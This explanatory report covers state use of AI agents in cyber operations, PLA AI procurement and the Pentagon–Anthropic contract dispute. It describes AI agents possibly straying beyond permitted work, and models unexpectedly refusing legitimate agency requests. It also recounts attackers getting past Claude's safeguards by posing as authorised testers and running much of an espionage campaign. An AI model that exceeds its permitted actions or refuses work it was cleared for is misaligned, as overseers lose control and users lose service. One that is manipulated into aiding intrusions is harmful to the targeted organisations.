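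Eubank's command bases its guardrails on what people have learned from operating, defending and attacking networks, and it plans to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time" as agents improve. Eubank said that none of the agents had "strayed" so far, which presumably means going beyond their permitted work, since Eubank also described agents making mistakes. The Army has not published how often the agents make errors, how serious those errors are or what an agent must achieve before the board trusts it to work alone. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether the command is relaxing its controls because the agents have become reliable enough or because supervising them takes too long.

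The task force avoids commercial frontier models. Eubank gave cost as one reason, since companies charge for the amount of text a model reads and writes, and agents working all day use a lot. Lexington is good evidence that an army now uses agents on a live network, but it shows little about what the most capable models could do there.

An earlier Army article, *Forging the Future*, called the command's adoption of AI "a methodical march" and listed planned pilots, including a tool for comparing signs of threats, a way to assign tasks to experts and a dashboard. By April 2026, Eubank was saying that developments expected in 12 to 18 months had already arrived, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026).

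### Project Griffin

Project Griffin began with an exercise that month. The Army invited 14 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to the Pentagon to work through an imaginary crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an enemy launched thousands of autonomous cyberattacks at once. According to AFCEA, the Army then drew up a list of about 20 capabilities it might need and narrowed it to three projects, the first of which was Griffin.

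The Army published a solicitation in August for agents that would read data from its network sensors and act against intruders faster than people can. According to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026), administrators must be able to set "confidence thresholds", which determine how sure the software has to be before it takes a given action. For example, they might let it block a suspicious address at 70% confidence but require 95% before it disconnects a server. The software must also log everything it does and include an "undo" function and a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions within seconds.

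These requirements partly address the problem that appeared in the Swedish test, where defenders disabled healthy computers because of false alarms. An undo function can reconnect a server, but a unit may already have spent an hour without it. A threshold is only useful if the software's confidence is well founded, because an agent that reports 95% confidence in everything will pass almost any threshold.

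Army officials also worried about the agents' own security. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, warned that an enemy could attack vulnerable agents and make the network less safe. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Sok called the incident a "reality check".

The Army received more than 100 proposals and cut them to ten, then to two, from Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, a technology contractor. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reports that the awards total $2.6 million. That is about 0.01% of the $20.5 billion the Pentagon requested for cyber in 2027, so Griffin is still a small experiment. Amazon had also taken part in the April exercise, where it helped the Army think about what it needed to buy.

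Griffin's stated purpose is defensive. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, said the Army wanted agents to "securely scale network defense and disruption", a phrase that comes almost word for word from the White House's cyber strategy of March 2026, which Just Security quotes. Pugh was probably repeating national policy, so his remark is weak evidence that Griffin itself will be used for attacks. The strategy, however, commits the government to using agents for both defense and disruption.

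### The NSA and Mythos

The NSA has confirmed much less than the Army. Citing two sources, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, although the Pentagon had barred the company as a supplier. It was unclear what the agency was doing with the model, but most other organisations with access were using it to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

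In early June, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, helping staff use the model and adapt it for particular purposes. The story, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relied on people familiar with the arrangement. One source said Mythos would be useful for breaking into the networks of countries such as China or Iran. The sources did not know whether the engineers were helping with any active operation.

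Small Wars Journal (2026) said the use of Mythos in offensive missions was unconfirmed, and TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* said it was unclear whether the NSA was using it in live operations. Many other outlets repeated the story, but they relied on the same Financial Times report, so they don't corroborate it. TechRepublic also mentions a March report that the Pentagon had used Claude before and during the Iran war. The Pentagon could have used Claude to summarise intelligence rather than attack networks, so this is not evidence of AI hacking either.

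The evidence that the NSA had access is good, because different reporters heard it from different sources. The evidence for offensive work is weaker, though such work would not be surprising, since hacking foreign networks is part of the agency's job. Nobody has publicly identified a target or a result, and "offensive operations" could mean anything from searching foreign software for flaws to running an intrusion.

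Some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5 later in June, after the Trump administration's order led Anthropic to shut it off. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* attributes this to two anonymous people, one of whom said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. The Economist's defence editor, citing a US official, said some access also ended because the NSA's red teams, which test the agency's networks by attacking them, no longer had authority to use Mythos. They had received it through Project Glasswing.

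The same official said Senator Warner had misunderstood the NSA director's remarks about the exercise on classified systems. This makes Warner's version less credible, although the source is again anonymous.

The interruption may have been brief, as *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by July 1 the government was preparing to lift the restrictions and users expected to get Mythos 5 back. Even so, one of the world's best-funded spy agencies had lost a tool because of a dispute between the government and a supplier. Cyber Command's plan to switch between companies' models would limit that kind of disruption. The command's chief AI officer told Axios that its systems had to be ready even if operators wanted "an open-source made-in-China model".

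### The Claude Code espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the most detailed case outside the United States. Anthropic said it had caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got around Claude's safeguards by pretending to be authorised security testers. Anthropic said only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

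Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each intrusion. SecureWorld (2025) reports that Anthropic attributed the campaign to China with "high confidence". At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second.

Security researchers doubted parts of this account. Toby Murray's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that Anthropic did not publish "indicators of compromise", technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same hackers have attacked them. Investigators normally publish these, and without them outsiders can't easily verify who was responsible or how much damage the campaign did. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that other experts thought Anthropic had played down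 the human role, perhaps to make its product look more powerful.

Part of the disagreement is about what the 80–90% figure measures. If an agent sends 1,000 requests while its operators make five decisions, the agent has carried out more than 99% of the steps. But people still controlled the operation if those decisions included choosing the victim and what to steal. An ordinary scanning program can also make thousands of requests without any AI. The percentage shows that the hackers delegated much of the labour, but it is a poor measure of how much skill they delegated.

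Marketing alone doesn't easily explain why Anthropic admitted that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery. Fortune (2025) took this to mean that fully autonomous attacks were still unlikely. Anthropic could also see the hackers' instructions, which outside experts could not. Its account is therefore fairly strong evidence that the campaign happened and that Claude did much of the routine work, but the exact share and the link to the Chinese state rest on Anthropic's word. Both AI models and attackers' methods have improved since, so the mistakes Claude made in 2025 are a poor guide to what a similar group could do now.

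The group took a risk by using an American company's model, because Anthropic could watch what it was doing and close its accounts. Hackers can now avoid that risk by running an open-weight model of similar ability on their own computers, where no AI company will see their instructions. Company investigations will therefore probably miss a growing share of state use.

### Russia, North Korea and Iran

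In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported malicious software that used Qwen, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write commands for collecting information and documents from infected computers. The team attributed the software, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has reason to publicise Russian attacks, but other investigators could examine the software.

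North Korea's best-documented use of AI has been to earn money. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Koreans were using Claude to get remote jobs at large American technology companies and do the work. Some could not program or write professional English without it. Their salaries help fund the North Korean government. This is fraud more than cyberwarfare, although an employee with a company password would also be well placed to steal the company's data.

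Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups used its Gemini models more than any other state's hackers did. The groups used the models to study defence organisations, look up known software flaws and write deceptive messages. Google found that the models made hackers more productive but did not give them new kinds of attack. It reached that finding almost two years ago, before models could reliably carry out long tasks.

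Misuse has become broader. Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 covers 37 labelled groups, according to Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, while the espionage report ten months earlier covered one. These numbers do not measure growth in state hacking, because the September report was a general survey and some of its groups may be criminals with no connection to a state.

### Speed, staff and fear of the adversary

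Officials usually give speed as a reason for using agents. Eubank said an agent had done in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. But Eubank did not describe the task or compare the quality of the results, and may have picked an unusually good example. The Claude campaign is better evidence because it involved real targets and a pace no human team could match.

Speed also creates pressure to supervise less. Suppose an agent needs two days for a task and people need two weeks to review the result. Making the agent twice as fast saves one day out of 16, while halving the review saves seven. A commander who wants faster operations will soon try to shorten the review. Eubank has already said that if AI only assists people, "we're going to be more behind than we believe".

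A shortage of staff is a plausible motive, but the Army has offered less evidence for it. Eubank told DefenseScoop that the command had to "augment our workforce" and that agents were the fastest way to do so. The Army's main platform for defensive cyber data also collects enormous amounts of information, according to DVIDS's *Speed as a Weapon*, and people or software have to read it. But the command has not said how many posts it can't fill or how many hours the agents save. The North Korean case is more convincing because the workers used Claude to do jobs they otherwise lacked the skills for.

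Fear of the adversary also has a factual basis, since Chinese and Russian groups had used AI in real operations before the Army created Task Force Lexington. However, the exercise behind Griffin involved a hypothetical attack far larger than any publicly known case, and the companies helping the Army prepare for such an attack also sell cyber defences. The officials involved want more than protection. Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, asked industry for tools that would give the Army a "competitive advantage over our adversaries".

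An adversary's use of AI is a direct reason to build better defences, as Griffin is meant to do, but a weaker reason to build tools for attacking that adversary. Breaking into a Chinese network does not by itself keep Chinese hackers out of an American one. A person close to Anthropic argued to the Financial Times that a good defence depends on building a good attack. The argument is sound for the NSA's red teams, which attack American systems to fix them. Operations against China or Iran need a different justification, such as gathering intelligence or disrupting an attack at its source, and the NSA would have those reasons even if no other country used AI.

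## Statistics on research spending, publications and military purchases

Defence money usually adds to private research instead of displacing it, at least in the industries economists have studied. This is less clear for frontier AI, where companies already spend far more than governments. In the US Air Force's small-business programme, awards worked best when companies proposed their own ideas, and China's army has been asking for systems built on commercial language models. In both cases the military pays for technology that is largely civilian. It is hard to tell from purchase records how much of the demand is for cyberwarfare.

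### What follows a rise in public funding

When a defence ministry gives an industry more money for research, companies may spend it on projects they would have paid for anyway, or the ministry's projects may draw scientists away from private ones. Economists call this crowding out. The opposite, crowding in, can happen when a company also uses a publicly funded laboratory for its own research, or when it invests in the hope of winning military orders later.

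Simply comparing industries can't show which effect is larger, because government money will look more effective than it is if it goes to industries that are already growing, and less effective if it props up struggling ones. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, addressed this problem with data on industries in OECD countries, most of them wealthy, and on firms in France.

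Their solution was to use changes in *predicted* defence research spending. Roughly, this means dividing a country's total defence research budget among industries according to their usual shares. If aerospace normally gets 40% and a new threat leads the government to add $1 billion to the total, the prediction for aerospace rises by $400 million. For an industry that normally gets 2%, it rises by only $20 million. The government raised the total because of the threat, not because aerospace companies had promising ideas that year. If private research then grows faster in aerospace than elsewhere, the defence money is a plausible cause. (The same threat may also lead companies to expect more weapons orders, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the research money from the effect of those orders.)

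Moretti and colleagues found that a 10% increase in government-funded research leads on average to a 5–6% increase in privately funded research. The dollar amounts depend on how much each side was already spending. If the government was funding $1 billion of an industry's research and companies $2 billion, an extra $100 million of public money would lead companies to add $100–120 million. If companies had been spending only $500 million, they would add $25–30 million.

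The same arithmetic shows why the result may not apply to frontier AI. In an industry where companies spend $100 billion on research and the government spends $1 billion, the estimate, applied mechanically, implies that another $100 million from the government would bring in $5–6 billion from companies, or more than $50 for every public dollar. That is hard to believe. The estimate is an average, and it makes most sense for industries where public money is a large share of total research spending.

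Aerospace also differs from AI in who buys the products. An aircraft maker with a military research contract has a strong reason to invest its own money, because the same government may later buy the aircraft. AI companies have many customers besides the government. They also compete for scarce chips and researchers, so a big government order could take some of these away from private projects. The $46 billion the Pentagon has requested for AI computing might therefore crowd out more private investment than the same sum would in an industry with spare capacity.

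Moretti and colleagues also found that public funding in one country raises private research in the same industry in other countries. A government that pays for research to get ahead of its rivals may therefore help the rivals' companies. But China is not an OECD member, so the result is only indirect evidence about the competition between China and the United States.

### Companies just above and below the line

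The second study covers much smaller sums. The US government's Small Business Innovation Research programme pays small companies to develop technology, and the Air Force runs one of the programme's largest branches. Traditionally, the Air Force described exactly what it wanted, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it added "Open" competitions, in which a company could propose anything it thought the Air Force might need.

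*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches. Three officials independently score each proposal, and the Air Force funds the highest-ranked ones until the money runs out. Companies just above and just below the funding cutoff are probably about equally good, so later differences between them are likely to come from the award. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. The main analysis covers 2,283 companies that applied in 2017–19 and had never won such an award, and follows them until January 2023. It includes companies further from the cutoff but gives them less weight. The results were similar when the researchers kept only the two ranks on either side of the cutoff.

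An Open award raised a company's chance of later winning a military contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points. It raised the chance of getting venture capital by about 12 points and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. The traditional awards, which Howell and colleagues call Conventional, had no positive effect on any of these. They seemed to make a company more likely to win further awards from the same programme, though the evidence is weak. Policymakers worry about "SBIR mills", companies that live off repeated small awards without selling a product.

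A first-stage Open award is worth about $50,000, so 100 of them cost $5 million. They would lead about 11 more companies to win a military contract, at roughly $440,000 in award money per additional company. A hundred Conventional awards cost $15 million and would have no detectable effect on the number of companies winning military contracts. The true cost per additional company for Open awards is higher, because some winners later receive second-stage awards of $300,000 to $2 million. The estimates are imprecise, but the difference between the two kinds of award is clear.

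The effect of Open competitions on military contracts was no smaller, at 15.1 points, among 507 companies that had previously applied to Conventional competitions. This suggests that Open competitions did not succeed only because they attracted younger companies and more companies from places like Silicon Valley. Winners of Conventional competitions later obtained more patents when the competition was less specific. The effect on venture capital is less certain, because among the 507 companies it was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for age, size and type of technology.

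Howell and colleagues think Open awards work because companies know about useful technology that the military doesn't. A start-up adapts something it is already developing for private customers, finds an interested Air Force unit and can then show investors that the military may become a very large customer. So private research guides the military's choice of technology, and military money then leads to more private research.

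Anduril, which makes military software and drones, is the best-known example. It was founded in 2017 with venture capital, and its first US government contract was a $50,000 Open award from the Air Force in 2019. By the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in military contracts. With its venture backing, Anduril might have succeeded without the award, so its success is much weaker evidence than the comparison around the line.

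The researchers were partly insiders. Rathje works for the Air Force, and Howell held an unpaid government post in order to do the study. These positions gave them access to the losing companies' scores, which the comparison required and the Air Force never publishes. Congress has since required every part of the Pentagon with such a programme to hold Open competitions.

Half the companies in the study had about five employees or fewer. $50,000 and a letter from an Air Force unit can make a real difference to a company that size but would hardly matter to one the size of Amazon. Patents are also a poor measure of progress at companies that keep their best methods secret. The finding most likely to apply to large AI companies is the general one that a buyer who knows less than its suppliers should be careful about specifying the product.

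### Military-civil fusion in China

China's national policy for getting civilian technology into its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is called military-civil fusion. President Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to defence policy. Deng Xiaoping had begun encouraging state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well in 1978, but military-civil fusion puts more weight on the military's use of civilian technology. It is meant to give the PLA access to technology from the whole economy and to make the old arms makers compete with other companies for contracts. Officials have used the term less in public in recent years, but its goals appear unchanged.

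The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has collected public purchasing documents from China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) found 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. "AI-related" is a broad label that covers language models, drones, virtual reality and factory robots.

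The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that had won at least two, and 243 of these, or 72%, did not describe themselves as state-owned. McFaul and colleagues call them "nontraditional vendors". They won more contracts than either of the other groups, but far less money than the state-owned companies:

| Supplier | Total known value ($ million) | Share of total | Average contract ($) |
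|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 242.9 | 63% | 747,000 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 100.8 | 26% | 170,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 43.4 | 11% | 161,000 |

Whether China has opened its arms industry to outsiders therefore depends on whether one counts companies or money. Established state institutions still won the most contracts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92, and China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company, won 90. The leading nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20, including one for a system to process and translate speech.

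iFlytek Digital also shows how blurred the categories are. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, an AI company with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, until 2021, when a group that included iFlytek executives reportedly took it over. The researchers relied on what companies disclosed about themselves, and they expect that many of the nontraditional vendors have informal or hidden ties to the state. They also say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion caused the pattern they found. Companies might have sought the work without it, since a small public contract can lead to larger secret ones with better profit margins.

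The PLA's public buying of AI is growing. It published 1,039 award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20%. (The researchers give 16%, which doesn't match their own counts.) The value rose by 12.5%. But these sums are far too small to explain the growth of China's AI industry, so unless secret contracts are enormously larger, the PLA is not the industry's main source of money.

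### How much of it is for cyber operations

The best available figure is old. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, published in 2021, sorted 343 AI contracts from April to November 2020 by purpose:

| Purpose | Contracts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and other autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% |
| Intelligence and surveillance | 63 | 18% |
| Maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% |
| Information operations and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% |
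| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% |
| Target recognition | 14 | 4% |
| Other | 41 | 12% |

Cyber operations are only part of the 8%, which also includes propaganda and radio jamming. One of the contracts was for a platform to detect and give early warning of cyber threats, which sounds defensive. Vehicles were a much larger category, as in the Pentagon's budget.

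Cyber tools are probably more likely than most purchases to be missing from public records, because a public tender for an intrusion tool might help the intended victim prepare, while one for a warehouse system reveals little. The 8% figure overstates cyber's share of the public contracts but may understate its share of all contracts, so it is not good evidence that the PLA cared little about AI for cyberwarfare.

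Secrecy also makes estimates of total spending less reliable. CSET reported that 1.9% of the PLA's public contracts in those months were related to AI, and that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That amount is close to 1.9% of the PLA's equipment budget of about $86 billion. But 1.9% is the share of contracts by number, not value, and public contracts exclude most major weapons. If AI made up a smaller share of the secret budget, the true figure could be lower. CSET judged at the time that Chinese and American military spending on AI was about equal. That comparison is out of date, since the Pentagon's 2027 request for AI and joint command and control alone is $58.5 billion.

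In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 requests for bids from 2023 and 2024. They chose not to count the requests by purpose, because many were vague or covered several tasks, so this newer study does not update the 8%. One request was for an "active cyber defense" platform that would hunt for intruders, lure them with decoys and trace attacks to their source. Another was for software to test encryption methods, apparently including one that Japan's government used until 2013. Such software could help the PLA choose better encryption for itself, or read old messages it had intercepted.

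Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably experiments. A request does not show that anyone supplied the system or that it worked. Outsiders can't easily check the examples, because the documents are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues withheld the references as too sensitive.

Later documents link the PLA's cyber work directly to commercial models. In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range, a practice network for training and testing, that would work with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and others. The required functions included "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe this as evidence that the PLA is exploring such models to improve its cyber operations. That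 is a fair reading, though defenders also need realistic attacks to practise against.

McFaul and Bresnick wrote in April 2026, days before a congressional committee was due to discuss limits on China's access to American chips, and they favoured such limits. They point out that DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips. They also found requests for the chips themselves, including one from a PLA laboratory in May 2025 for 16 Nvidia H100s, which the United States bars companies from selling to China. The documents are good evidence that parts of the PLA want these chips and models, but they can't show how much the PLA depends on them, and many other requests require Chinese technology.

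DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so the PLA did not have to fund their development or become a DeepSeek customer to use them. This is the simplest form of spin-on, and it will be largely absent from spending statistics because a unit that downloads a model worth millions of dollars may record only the cost of the server that runs it.

### Research papers and the people who write them

Research papers are another form of public evidence of military interest. In 2020, units of the PLA's Strategic Support Force published work on electronic warfare systems that correct themselves as they operate. But the number of "military" AI papers depends heavily on how "military" is defined. Barto and Sutton's early work on reinforcement learning would count if the definition were based on military funding, but not if it required the authors to work for the armed forces. A Chinese university's paper could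 meet either definition, or meet neither and still be useful to the PLA. Comparing a count based on funding in one country with a count based on authors in another would mean little.

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The respondents overwhelmingly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were much less opposed to work on military logistics. In 2022 RAND published a survey of software engineers and other technical staff. Most of those in Silicon Valley were comfortable with various military uses of AI, but about a third of the respondents at three large technology companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses.

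Both surveys took place before the Pentagon gave its staff commercial chatbots and before general models could carry out long cyber operations. Their questions were about work with a known military purpose, which leaves out the work of engineers who improve a general model's programming skills and so, perhaps unintentionally, its hacking skills.

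## Contract disputes over military use of commercial AI

An AI company can refuse some military uses of its models, but it risks losing much more than the contract if it refuses the Pentagon. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, and the Pentagon labelled the company a risk to national security. A California court ruled the label illegal in August, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second version of it, issued under another law. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted broader terms. Google had already dropped its pledge against weapons a year before the dispute.

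### Google and Project Maven

The first big dispute over military use of commercial AI began inside Google. The Pentagon had launched Project Maven in 2017 to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone video by machine learning. When Google's part in it became public in March 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter saying that the company should not be in "the business of war", and some resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles, promising not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms.

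The pledge left room for other military work, and Google said it would keep helping armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Google's employees had influenced its decision to withdraw from Maven, but Palantir and other contractors took over, and the project grew into the targeting system that the Pentagon still uses.

Google removed the pledge on February 4, 2025. Executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that companies and democratic governments should work together on national security. The Pentagon had not publicly threatened Google. Google may have hoped for military contracts, and it won a large one five months later, but the timing alone does not prove that motive.

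### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic was already a military supplier when its dispute began. Much of the public evidence comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the uncontested facts. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into work across the Pentagon. Google, OpenAI and xAI won agreements with the same maximum value that summer.

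The military used Claude Gov, a version of Claude with looser rules than the commercial one. By January 2026, the usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it did not think Claude was reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill the wrong people. It objected to surveillance partly because, it said, the law did not anticipate what AI can do. An agency that lawfully buys phone location records, for example, has too few analysts to follow millions of people, but a model could assemble a profile of each person.

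Both limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude Gov to do and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exceptions. On January 9, 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

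Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military business, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs.

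Amodei publicly refused on February 26, saying that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth went further, announcing that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Taken literally, this barred contractors from using Claude even for non-military work such as payroll.

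The formal paperwork followed Hegseth's announcement. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo dated March 2, one working day later, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's newest model.

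### Why two courts ruled

Hegseth had used two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court. Section 3252, which Congress first passed in 2010, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. A company can challenge that decision in a federal trial court. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives a similar power but defines the risk more broadly, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear a challenge. Anthropic filed a case in each court on March 9.

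| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | Also covers "manipulating" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Against the Pentagon, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |

Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend those before it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war.

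In her August ruling, Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252, because Congress had been worried about hidden sabotage and Anthropic had argued openly about a contract. The Pentagon had also changed its explanation. Michael first said that Anthropic could shut off or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic answered that a model does not change once the military has installed it, and that the company cannot access it. The government then stopped defending Michael's claim and argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

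Lin also ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. In his memo, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for the higher risk. The two exceptions had been in force for two years, and no official had recorded a supply chain concern. Lin did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude, and wrote that it was free to choose any supplier.

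The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 act. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, since the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority found it irrelevant that Anthropic had no remote off switch, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot rely for ever on models "trapped in amber".

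Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The act lists "manipulate" with words such as "sabotage", so she thought it should mean something deliberately deceptive. On her reading, the act did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government disliked.

The two rulings conflict more over the government's motive than over the meaning of the laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower Section 3252. But Lin found that the government acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, while Katsas found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

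Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's explanation, since he threatened to impose the designation only if Anthropic refused to sign. Government lawyers later weakened that explanation by saying that the Pentagon would worry about tampering whatever the contract said. Lin's explanation fits the wider measures better, because a dispute over weapons does not explain why the federal housing finance agency had to stop using Claude. The D.C. Circuit ruled only on Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which was the easiest of the measures to defend.

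### Where the cases stand

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also complains that it received less protection than the law gives suspected foreign terrorist organisations, which can usually see and answer the unclassified evidence before the government designates them.

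The court had not decided on the petition by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the government. Three cases are a small sample, and even a rehearing would not guarantee Anthropic a win.

The exclusion under the 2018 act remains in force for now. Lin's ruling cancels the other designation. It also blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) said the government was likely to fight that ruling.

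### The military's argument

The Pentagon's argument is most convincing when it concerns training rather than off switches. A company can train a model to refuse certain requests, and nobody can read the model's weights to find every situation in which it will refuse. Suppose a unit uses an AI system to coordinate its defence against a drone swarm, and a new version refuses part of that job as forbidden autonomous killing. The unit might discover this only when the drones arrive. The military tests each version before using it but cannot test every situation. Katsas called the prospect of models "shutting down unexpectedly" in an important operation "deeply sobering".

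The commercial version of Claude had already declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The military was using a different version, but the episode shows that unwanted refusals do happen.

Michael also gave two reasons for distrusting Anthropic in particular. He said its leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to its limits. That would be a bad arrangement in combat. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found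 no evidence that the company had tried to stop it.

Another argument concerns democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president who wages war badly but not a company's chief executive. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief for the government, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Amodei himself had accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

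All this is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company. It is a weaker reason to call Anthropic a security risk, because every AI company trains its own models, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other "black box" systems. The Pentagon's best reply is that declining to buy Claude would not remove it from products that contractors had already built with it. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over investigating how each contractor used Claude. Lin thought ordinary purchasing rules could probably deal with subcontractors, and that nobody at the Pentagon had explained why they would not.

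### Refusal as a safeguard

Anthropic's supporters see a supplier's right to refuse as a check on the state. "Any lawful use" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because Congress may take years to regulate something that AI has just made possible, and the Pentagon writes many of its own rules on weapons. A model's developer may also know more than the customer about where the model fails. If the government can punish a developer for acting on that knowledge, other developers may keep quiet about their own models' failures.

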